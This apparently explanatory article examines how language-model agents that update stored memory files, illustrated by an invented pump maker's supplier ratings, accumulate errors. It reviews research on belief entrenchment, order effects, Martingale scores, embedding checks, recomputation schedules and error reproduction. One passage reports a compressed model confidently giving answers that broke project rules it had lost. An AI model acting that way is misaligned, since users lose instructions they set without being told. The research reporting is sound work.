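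For the supplier files, the number in which an error took over is more informative than the average number of errors per file, because the average can mislead. Chen and colleagues studied agents that answer questions from their own earlier records, add each answer to the records and never delete anything. When 90% of the starting records were false, most runs ended with records that were either nearly all true or nearly all false. Only 3.6% of 220 runs ended in between, compared with the 20.6% expected if the results had been spread evenly, so the average share of false records described very few runs. Larger models also ended up with false records, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had mostly false records at the end of all 20 of its runs.

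The test also works in reverse. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an agent's notes contained the false belief that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. After the researchers deleted this belief, the agent built taller towers. Deleting a useful technique from another agent's notes made that agent worse at building towers, so the first agent probably didn't improve just because its notes were shorter. The pump maker could delete a suspect sentence from a real file and rerun the later updates.

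### Changing only the verdict or the order

The tester can measure the prior weight by repeating the intensive-care experiment on a supplier file with an old risk rating of 10%, 50% or 90%, or with no old rating. If the average new ratings in the first three versions are 44%, 52% and 60%, the new rating rises by 16 points as the old one rises by 80, so the prior weight is 16/80, or 0.2.

This test is best run first with the whole evidence log in the prompt, because the correct weight on the stored assessment is then zero. If the prompt contains only notes, some weight may be reasonable, so a result of 0.2 would be harder to interpret.

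The order test gives the model the same evidence in different sequences. Psychologists call extra weight on early evidence a primacy effect and extra weight on late evidence a recency effect. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) notes that Hogarth and Einhorn found both in people. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes a version of the test for language models, in which researchers put one piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth on a list and filled the other places with neutral text. In two versions of Qwen3 and two of another model, Ibis0, the evidence changed the stated belief more when it came first.

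Order can matter even if the model never reads its own earlier assessment, so this test also needs a control in which the model recomputes the assessment from all the reports at once. Suppose that reversing twelve monthly delivery reports changes the estimated late rate by 9 points when the model updates the file month by month, but by 3 points when it reads all twelve together. Updating then accounts for roughly the other 6 points.

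The test needs reports whose order shouldn't matter, such as monthly counts of late deliveries when the task is to calculate the rate for the whole year. News about a second plant is unsuitable because reversing the reports would change the account of what happened. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) checked this with a statistical model, which reached the same final state whatever order the observations arrived in, while the language model could end up with different answers.

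### Why good revisions are unpredictable

The pump maker may not learn for years whether a rating was right. It can still check whether the model revises its ratings sensibly, because a rational forecaster can't predict the direction of its own next revision.

Let Y be 1 if the supplier fails and 0 if it doesn't, and let Iₜ be everything the forecaster knows in month t. Its forecast is the expected value of Y given that information:

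pₜ = E[Y | Iₜ]

Next month it will know Iₜ₊₁, which is the same information plus a new report. Averaging next month's forecast over all the reports that might arrive gives

E[pₜ₊₁ | Iₜ] = E[ E[Y | Iₜ₊₁] | Iₜ ] = E[Y | Iₜ] = pₜ

The middle step is the rule that the probability before a report equals the average of the probabilities after each possible report, weighted by how likely each report is. So the expected revision is zero. A forecaster who expected to raise the forecast next month would already have a reason to raise it now. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

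For example, suppose a supplier's risk of failure is 30%. Suppliers heading for failure produce a bad report 80% of the time, and healthy ones do so 20% of the time. The chance of a bad report is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%. A bad report would raise the risk to about 63%, and a good one would lower it to about 10%. The average of the two forecasts, weighted by the chance of each report, is 0.38 × 63% + 0.62 × 10%, or about 30%.

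### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a test. They collect many forecasts with their next revisions and fit a straight line:

revision = M × current forecast + constant + random variation

The slope M is the Martingale Score. For a rational forecaster it should be zero. A positive score means high forecasts tend to rise, or low ones tend to fall, compared with the rest. He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, a forecast 60 points higher than another will on average have a revision 6 points higher. A negative score means forecasts tend to move back toward the middle, which suggests the model overreacted earlier.

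They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, debates about values from an online forum, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. Another model read each step of the reasoning and estimated how strongly the tested model believed its answer. When a single model reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 scores were positive. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for values and 0.057 for paper acceptance. The published figure for paper acceptance is 0.086, which is the average after removing the minus signs from the scores. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, 12 of 18 scores were negative, though none was statistically significant.

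In forecasting, scores further from zero were associated with less accurate predictions. A score of zero corresponded to forecasts slightly more accurate than always answering 50%, and a score of 0.04 to forecasts slightly less accurate than that. He and colleagues didn't show the same link for the paper decisions. They suspect the conference's verdicts were too noisy.

The models received no new outside evidence during their reasoning, so these results don't show how they would treat a new supplier report. The score also misses some serious faults. If a model raised every rating by 10 points, the constant would absorb the change and M would be zero. M would also be zero if the model copied January's rating every month, because there would be no revisions to predict. A supplier file that never changed would pass the test, and only known outcomes or a comparison with full recomputation would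 reveal the problem.

Noise causes another problem. If one reading of the model's belief is too high by chance, the next will probably be lower, which looks like overreaction. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, show that noise with variance σ² gives even a rational forecaster an expected score of

M = −σ² / (variance of the true forecasts + σ²)

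Suppose the true risk ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and each reading has an error of 5 points. A rational model would score −25/425, or about −0.06. A model with a true score of +0.06 would appear to score almost zero.

Akke and colleagues remove this bias by using the forecast from one step earlier. They divide the earlier forecast's covariance with the latest revision by its covariance with the current forecast. The noise in the earlier reading doesn't affect the latest revision, so it averages out. On a simulated rational forecaster, the method changed the score from −0.035 to +0.002.

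With this correction, Akke and colleagues found that five leading models overreacted to new results when choosing chemistry and biology experiments. Beliefs moved about three times as much at the first update as at later ones. He and colleagues found the opposite, but Akke and colleagues gave the models new data in every round. A model's view may well become more entrenched while it reasons without new data, then change too much when a result arrives.

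A related test compares how far forecasts move with how much uncertainty they remove. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) explains that for a rational forecaster, the expected squared change in p equals the expected fall in p(1 − p). Both are 0.067 in the supplier example. If a risk rating swings back and forth while staying just as uncertain, it has moved too much. Noise also inflates measured movement, so this test needs a similar correction.

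The overall average can hide errors in both directions. In one experiment, people treated very weak evidence as about twice as strong as it was and gave strong evidence too little weight. A model that did the same would overreact to routine supplier reports and underreact to a failed audit, so the pump maker should look at the two kinds of report separately.

### Comparing revisions with people's

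A tester can also judge a model's revisions against those of human forecasters. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) introduced EvolveCast, a set of 1,613 pairs of forecasting questions and news items. The questions came from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and each had at least 100 human forecasts. A model answered each question first without news and then with a news headline. The researchers compared the change in the model's probability with the change in the average human forecast.

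The researchers conclude that models often revise in the right direction but by too little. Their evidence on direction is weak. They classed each change as up, down or unchanged, and the best model matched the direction of the human revision only 35% of the time, about what random guessing among three options would achieve. When they asked directly which way the news should move the forecast, the best result was 49%. Giving the two larger reasoning models all the news so far, instead of just the latest item, lowered their agreement by about three points.

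The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. They had to answer on a scale from 1 to 10, which is too coarse to express a rise from 60% to 65%. The human average may have moved because of news the model never saw. Because the second prompt didn't include the first forecast, the test measures a response to news and can't detect anchoring on a stored rating.

Jenkins and Cardei criticise a natural next step, which is to rank models by how much their forecasts improve as evidence accumulates. They showed each model four levels of evidence, from none to a full briefing, and measured the average improvement per level, called the update slope. Let a₀ be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer at the start. If the forecasts never move away from the truth,

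update slope ≤ 0.4 × (1 − a₀)

A model that starts at 50% can improve by at most 20 points per level on this measure, while one that starts at 90% can improve by at most 4. Similarly, a pipeline that starts with a bad January file may seem more responsive than one that starts with a good file because it has more to correct. The pump maker should compare update methods that start from the same file, or at least account for starting accuracy. When Jenkins and Cardei did this, the link between early improvement and final accuracy became about three times as strong.

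They also found that preparing the evidence with knowledge of the outcome can inflate the results. A language model wrote the briefings. When it knew the answer but was told not to reveal it, the average probability of the correct outcome rose from 52% to 69%. When it didn't know the answer, the average rose only to 57%. The briefings written without the answer may have contained weaker evidence, so leaked hints might not explain the whole gap. Even so, whoever selects old supplier reports for a test shouldn't know which suppliers later failed.

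### Why embedding distance can miss a reversed verdict

An automatic way to look for errors is to measure how far the meaning of a summary has moved from its records. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose this as part of a framework called SSGM. A program turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then calculates

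drift = 1 − cosine similarity(memory, original records)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. In the paper's example, repeated summaries turn "I like mild spicy food" into "likes spicy food" and then "loves very spicy food". Lam and colleagues' proposal is conceptual, and they didn't test whether the distance would detect this change.

There is good reason to doubt that embedding distance reliably detects a reversal in meaning. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that embedding similarity depends mainly on topic, and "The horse is white" has the same topic as "The horse is not white". *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with a sentence about funding that "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave 0.98, so the negation registered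 as the smaller change. Similarly, deleting "not" from "not at risk of insolvency" in a supplier file could barely change the embedding distance.

Embedding distance can also rise when nothing is wrong. A good summary leaves out most of a long log, and that alone may make its embedding differ from the log's. A sudden jump in distance between two versions of a file is still worth checking, but a small distance is no evidence that the verdict is right.

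Filtering with embeddings before a more careful check can reintroduce the problem. *DyadMem* (2026), a memory benchmark, generally counts two entries as matching if their similarity is at least 0.82. It routinely checks only pairs between 0.67 and 0.82 with another model, which judges whether each entry implies the other. A negated sentence that scored 0.98 would pass without that check.

A safer method is to split the summary into separate claims and check each against the records. *MemGuard* (2026) uses a model for this and instructs it to pay particular attention to negation, quantities, times and who each statement is about. For the supplier file, the checker would compare "two unpaid invoices" with the March report and find that the report describes the invoices as disputed. The checker can make mistakes too, so a person should check a sample of its decisions, including some claims it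 accepted.

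## When to recompute in full, and from which records

The paired comparison shows how much accuracy a pipeline loses by updating. The pump maker can recover some of that accuracy by rebuilding the supplier's file from the monthly reports, but recomputing takes more computation than updating, and the reports may be incomplete or slanted. The pump maker therefore has to decide when to recompute and which records the model should read.

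### Four policies

The pump maker could recompute a file every time a report arrives, on a fixed schedule, or when an event casts doubt on the old file. It could also recompute a random sample of its files as an audit.

| Policy | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Every time | Any error inherited from an earlier file | Errors in the reports, or in how the model reads them |
| On a schedule | Slow damage that nobody has noticed | Errors made since the last recomputation |
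| On a trigger | Errors with a recognisable cause, soon after it appears | Errors that no later event draws attention to |
| On a random sample | Faults in the pipeline, and how common they are | Errors in the files outside the sample |

A company that seldom reads its files can wait to write each one until someone needs it. Suppose a recomputation costs $0.50 and an update costs $0.05. Twelve monthly updates cost $0.60, so if a buyer opens the file once a year, writing it from scratch that day costs less than keeping it up to date. The drawback is that nobody gets a warning between readings.

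The most obvious reason to recompute is that a new report contradicts the file. Links between notes can show which ones the report affects, and repairing those may be enough. But if the file has been wrong for months, later notes may depend on the mistake without any recorded link, so a full recomputation is safer. A corrected source is another good reason to recompute. If the supplier reissues January's delivery figures, an update can't remove the old figures from a stored late rate, because the model no longer has them.

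The pump maker should also recompute when it changes the model or the scoring rubric, since a new model that updates an old file starts from the old model's judgments. It should first run both models on the same reports for a few dozen suppliers. Otherwise, if the new model scores more strictly, the company could mistake a supplier's lower score for a decline in its performance.

High-stakes decisions justify a full recomputation at almost any price. If one update adds 1 percentage point to the chance that the file is wrong, a $0.50 recomputation pays for itself whenever a mistake would cost more than $50. A mistake in choosing a sole supplier of castings could cost far more.

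Even so, triggers can miss an inconspicuous error, such as the "two unpaid invoices", for years. Unless someone has to make a big decision about that supplier, the March report will be reread only in a scheduled recomputation or an audit.

Random audits repair few files, but they measure how well the pipeline works. If a company with 500 suppliers recomputes 20 randomly chosen files a month, each supplier has only a 39% chance of being checked within a year. But if the first 60 files contain no serious error, the share of all files with one is probably below 5%, because at a 5% error rate the chance of drawing 60 clean files would be less than 5%. A sensible default is to use triggers for the known risks, a schedule for everything else, and a few audits to check whether the schedule is frequent enough.

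### Choosing the interval

Suppose the pump maker recomputes a file once every n months and updates it in the other months. Let F be the cost of a recomputation, U the cost of an update, and h the average cost of having a wrong file for a month. Each update adds d to the probability that the file is wrong, compared with a file recomputed that month.

Over n months, the company pays for one recomputation and n − 1 updates. The added probability of error is zero in the month of the recomputation, then d, then 2d, and so on up to (n − 1)d, so it averages (n − 1)d/2. The average monthly cost is therefore

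cost(n) = U + (F − U)/n + hd(n − 1)/2

A longer interval spreads the extra cost of the recomputation over more months but leaves more errors in the file. The total is lowest when (F − U)/n² = hd/2, which gives

n = √(2(F − U) / (hd))

The recomputed file may contain errors too. If they are equally likely whatever the interval, they don't affect the answer.

Suppose a recomputation costs $0.50, an update costs $0.05, and each update adds 0.01 to the probability of an error. A wrong file costs $2 a month on average, including the many months in which nobody acts on it. The best interval between recomputations is then √(0.90 / 0.02) ≈ 6.7, or about 7 months.

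| Months between recomputations | Average monthly cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | $0.500 |
| 3 | $0.220 |
| 5 | $0.180 |
| 7 | $0.174 |
| 10 | $0.185 |
| 24 | $0.299 |

The exact interval matters little, since anything from 5 to 10 months costs at most about 6% more than the best choice. This flexibility helps because d is hard to measure. If a paired comparison finds that 11 updates lower accuracy by 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 14, then d is about 0.007 but could plausibly range from 0.002 to 0.013. The best time between full recomputations would be 16 months at the low end of that range and 6 months at the high end.

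The formula assumes that error keeps growing at the same rate. It may instead level off, if later reports correct old mistakes about as fast as updates introduce new ones. Suppose the added error is still 1 percentage point after the first update but levels off at 4. Compared with never recomputing, a recomputation then removes 4 points of error in its first month, 3 in the next, 2.25 in the one after, and so on, for a total of 16. At $2 per wrong file, that saves $0.32, which is less than the extra $0.45 that the recomputation costs. Recomputing on a schedule would therefore never pay for itself, though recomputing on a trigger still could. If the error levelled off at 10 points instead, the best interval would be 8 or 9 months, not much longer than in the original example.

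The best interval between full recomputations also gets longer as the log grows, because a recomputation costs more with each added report, while an update stays cheap as long as the file has a length limit. If F doubles to $1.00, the best interval becomes about 10 months, and at $2.00 it becomes about 14. The interval grows with the square root of F, so a log four times as long roughly doubles it.

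### What falling prices change

If both model costs in the example fell tenfold, the best interval would drop from about 7 months to about 2. Once F − U is less than hd ($0.02 here), the pump maker should recompute in full every time.

Falling prices shorten the best interval between full recomputations. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In one of their examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. At the 13-fold rate, the pump maker's best interval would fall to 2 months within a year, and after about 15 months the company should recompute in full every time.

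But the decline slows as a level of performance gets older. Roodman and Bye estimate that it is 75-fold a year when a level is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the slower rate, the pump maker would reach the same point after about two years. The pace also depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one math benchmark and 3.23-fold a year on another.

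Companies also get these savings only if they switch to cheaper models of the same quality. *The Price of Progress* reports that the cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose, because the models in use became larger. A company that always buys the strongest model may see no fall in F.

The cost of people's time can matter more than either trend. If an employee spends $5 worth of time checking each recomputed file, F rises to $5.50 and the best interval to 23 months. A tenfold fall in model prices would then shorten the interval by only about a month. As models get cheaper, it becomes more worthwhile to have people check only the files whose recomputed version differs from the old one.

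### How Claude and ChatGPT refresh their memories

A similar choice arises in how AI assistants store memories of their users. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves individual topics during a chat instead of summarising it afterwards. A small number of organisations still have the older system, which keeps one summary of the user's chats and updates it every 24 hours. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the daily update rebuilds the summary from all the chats or revises the previous version.

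When Anthropic moved users to the newer system, it gave them until September 9, 2026 to export their old memory. Anyone who thought Claude had forgotten something could paste the old text back in and highlight the missing part. This is a simple way to keep a replacement from losing facts, but it depends on the user noticing what is missing.

ChatGPT's newer memory comes from a background process that draws on many conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the example of a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore, which the process changes to the past tense once the trip is over. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes the process as continually updating a broader summary. It doesn't specify how often the summary is refreshed or when, if ever, the process starts again without the old one.

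In Claude's older memory system, deleting a conversation removes it from the summary. In the newer one, topics saved from a deleted conversation normally stay until the user deletes them too. Nobody can check or recompute those topics, because their source is gone. In ChatGPT, by contrast, deleting the remembered information and turning memory off leaves the old chats in place. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats if the user later turns memory back on.

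### Keep the originals

A company can only recompute from records it still has. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends saving the original record in a form that nobody can alter and treating all notes as copies that a program can rebuild. Each note includes its source and the versions of the extraction step and the note format. When the format changes, the system rebuilds the notes from the record.

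Summaries are a poor substitute for the original records. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) had Claude compress 2,000 facts about drugs into a summary about one thirty-seventh as long. Claude could then answer only 40% of questions about those facts. To the rest, it replied that it didn't have the information, and it made up no answers.

Lost instructions were harder to notice. Zahn and Chana put 20 unusual project rules, such as using only data centres in the European Union, into a long conversation and compressed it repeatedly. After one round of compression, 91% of the rules remained, compared with 62% after two and 46% after three. The model kept giving confident answers that broke the lost rules. A supplier file could lose a rule such as "never order pressure castings from the second plant" in the same way, so rules need the same protected field as buyers' corrections.

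If privacy law or storage limits force the pump maker to delete old reports, it should first extract what a later recomputation will need, such as the number of deliveries and how many were late. It should take this information from the reports themselves, because the current file may already be missing some of it.

### Long logs and unlucky runs

A model that has every report may still be unable to use them all. In Zahn and Chana's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question correctly with 7,000 facts in its prompt, or about 195,000 tokens. With 8,000 facts, the request exceeded the length limit and failed. GPT-4o's accuracy had already dropped to zero at 3,000 facts. These questions were simple lookups with one right answer. A judgment that draws on the whole log is harder, as the *STALE* results showed.

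When the log no longer fits in the context window, the model can summarise each report once and merge the summaries, or it can recompute one judgment at a time from the relevant reports. To reassess insolvency risk, for example, it needs the accounts, invoices and payment history but not the inspection reports. However, any relevant report that the search misses will have no effect on the result.

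A single recomputation may also be wrong by chance and replace a sound file with a worse one. The pump maker could run three recomputations and take the middle rating. If each run were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, at least two of the three would be right about 90% of the time. The gain will be smaller in practice, because runs of the same model tend to share mistakes. Three runs also triple the cost, which in the invented example lengthens the best interval between recomputations from 7 months to 12. A cheaper rule is to recompute once and repeat only if the new rating differs from the old one by more than the usual variation between runs.

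### Errors that come back

Recomputing a file can bring back a mistake that someone has removed, even when the log is complete. Suppose a file wrongly describes a supplier as short of cash. Because of this, buyers place smaller orders and request repeated credit checks, and the next few reports mention both. Someone then deletes the mistake and has the model recompute the file from the log, which includes these reports. The model concludes from them that the supplier is short of cash.

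*Error reproduction* occurs when a deleted error returns because the model writes the new assessment from records the error influenced. The term comes from *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026), a study of agents that learn from their own past tasks. An agent acts on a wrong rule, and the system saves a record of those actions. Deleting the rule doesn't change the record, so a model can later draw the same wrong rule from it.

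Wang and colleagues write the probability that this process stores another faulty rule, each time the model writes one, as

q × α × η

where q is the probability that the model reads records made under a faulty rule, α is the probability that it then writes a faulty rule itself, and η is the probability that the system stores the result. With invented values of 50%, 30% and 80%, the product is 12%. A designer can reduce any of the three, by leaving out suspect records, by improving how the model reads them, or by checking rules before storing them.

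Anti-Persistence, the paper's own design, stores no rules, so η is zero. It keeps records of past tasks and whether each succeeded. For a new task, it looks up a few similar records and either shows them to the agent directly or has a model turn them into guidance, such as a plan or a list of mistakes to avoid. After the task, the system discards any guidance and keeps the new record.

They tested it with three models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and school science experiments. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, and the researchers measured success on separate tasks with the memory frozen. The table averages the final results over the nine combinations of model and task type.

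| What the memory keeps | Success rate | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 53.5% | 9.5 |
| Abstractions (rules, summaries and strategies) | 49.0% | 10.2 |
| Both | 49.3% | 9.5 |
| Records, with temporary guidance | 59.9% | 9.3 |

Anti-Persistence outperformed both stored records and stored abstractions in all nine combinations. Adding abstractions to the records lowered the average success rate from 53.5% to 49.3%, so keeping conclusions with the evidence was worse than keeping the evidence alone. The saving in model calls was negligible.

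The agents with stored records received no guidance, so the 6.4-point lead over them doesn't isolate the effect of discarding guidance. A more direct test gave the agent guidance in both versions and changed only whether the system stored it afterwards.

| Model and task | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 54.7% | 26.7% | +28.0 |
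| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% | +12.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0% | 92.7% | +3.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% | +6.7 |

Discarding guidance helped every time, though by widely varying amounts. This is good evidence against storing conclusions in these tasks. It doesn't show that error reproduction caused the harm, because a stored rule can also do harm directly when the agent follows it again.

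The evidence that harmful rules lead to more harmful rules is only correlational. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if agents that had retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than agents that hadn't. In most of the six settings they examined, a new rule was more likely to be flagged if it came from records made under a flagged rule, by as much as 55 points. But some rules may have been flagged because agents retrieved them for harder tasks, and new rules drawn from those tasks would then look harmful too. Wang and colleagues also lacked the group sizes needed to judge how reliable the gaps are, and they don't claim causation.

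Checking rules before storing them had mixed results. When GPT-5.5 screened each new rule on the shopping tasks, the success rate rose from 38.7% to 46.0% for an agent that stored only abstractions. But adding the screened rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. Neither result has a measure of uncertainty, but they suggest that a rule can pass a check and still be unhelpful in a particular task.

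The pump maker can't discard everything, because buyers need a rating between reports. But at each recomputation it can discard the narrative, keep the reports and outcomes, and have the model write the reasoning from scratch. This wouldn't remove the slant from the reports. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their design, where temporary guidance still affects the records the system keeps.

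To look for such a slant, the pump maker could note on each record which version of the file its author had read. It could then recompute the file twice, once from all the records and once from only those that its suspicions couldn't have affected, such as audited accounts. If the supplier looks short of cash only in the first version, the conclusion probably comes from the pump maker's own behaviour. The second version will contain less evidence, so it is better as a check than as a replacement. If the two versions disagree, the pump maker may need new evidence, such as a bank reference.

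### Replacing the old file

A recomputed file shouldn't automatically overwrite the old one, since either may be correct where the other is wrong or incomplete. The pump maker could replace the old file in five steps.

1. Recompute the file without showing the model the old rating or narrative. Remove the old rating from emails and meeting notes in the log as well.
2. Compare the two files claim by claim. Two files with the same rating can disagree about the facts, and their errors may happen to cancel out.
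3. Trace each difference to the reports. The person or model doing this should see the competing claims in random order, without knowing which is older.
4. Keep the claims that the reports support and mark the others as disputed or remove them. Then have the model write a new rating from the settled facts.
5. Log what changed and why, along with the date, the model, the rubric and the reports used. Archive the old file so that someone can undo the change.

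Here is an invented comparison for the casting supplier.

| Old file | Recomputed file | What the records show | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unpaid invoices | Two disputed invoices | March report: disputed | Use the new claim |
| All castings come from one plant | Castings come from two plants | August report: second plant opened | Use the new claim |
| Large castings need eight weeks' notice | No mention | January report: eight weeks | Restore the old claim |
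| Late deliveries in May were the carrier's fault | Late deliveries in May were the supplier's fault | May report blames the supplier; a buyer later confirmed a carrier strike by phone | Restore the old claim and add the call to the log |
| Insolvency risk 70% | Insolvency risk 40% | Depends on the claims above | Rate again |

The call about the carrier strike shows why corrections need a permanent record. The buyer had corrected the file but not the log, so the recomputation repeated the May report's mistake. Without the comparison, the new file would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and every later recomputation would have repeated the error.

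The company can also use the logged reasons to improve the pipeline. If most changes correct careless paraphrases, the model should copy more of the original wording. If most correct outdated claims, the company needs better triggers. If the old file often turns out to be right, the recomputation needs work, and running it more often would only add mistakes.
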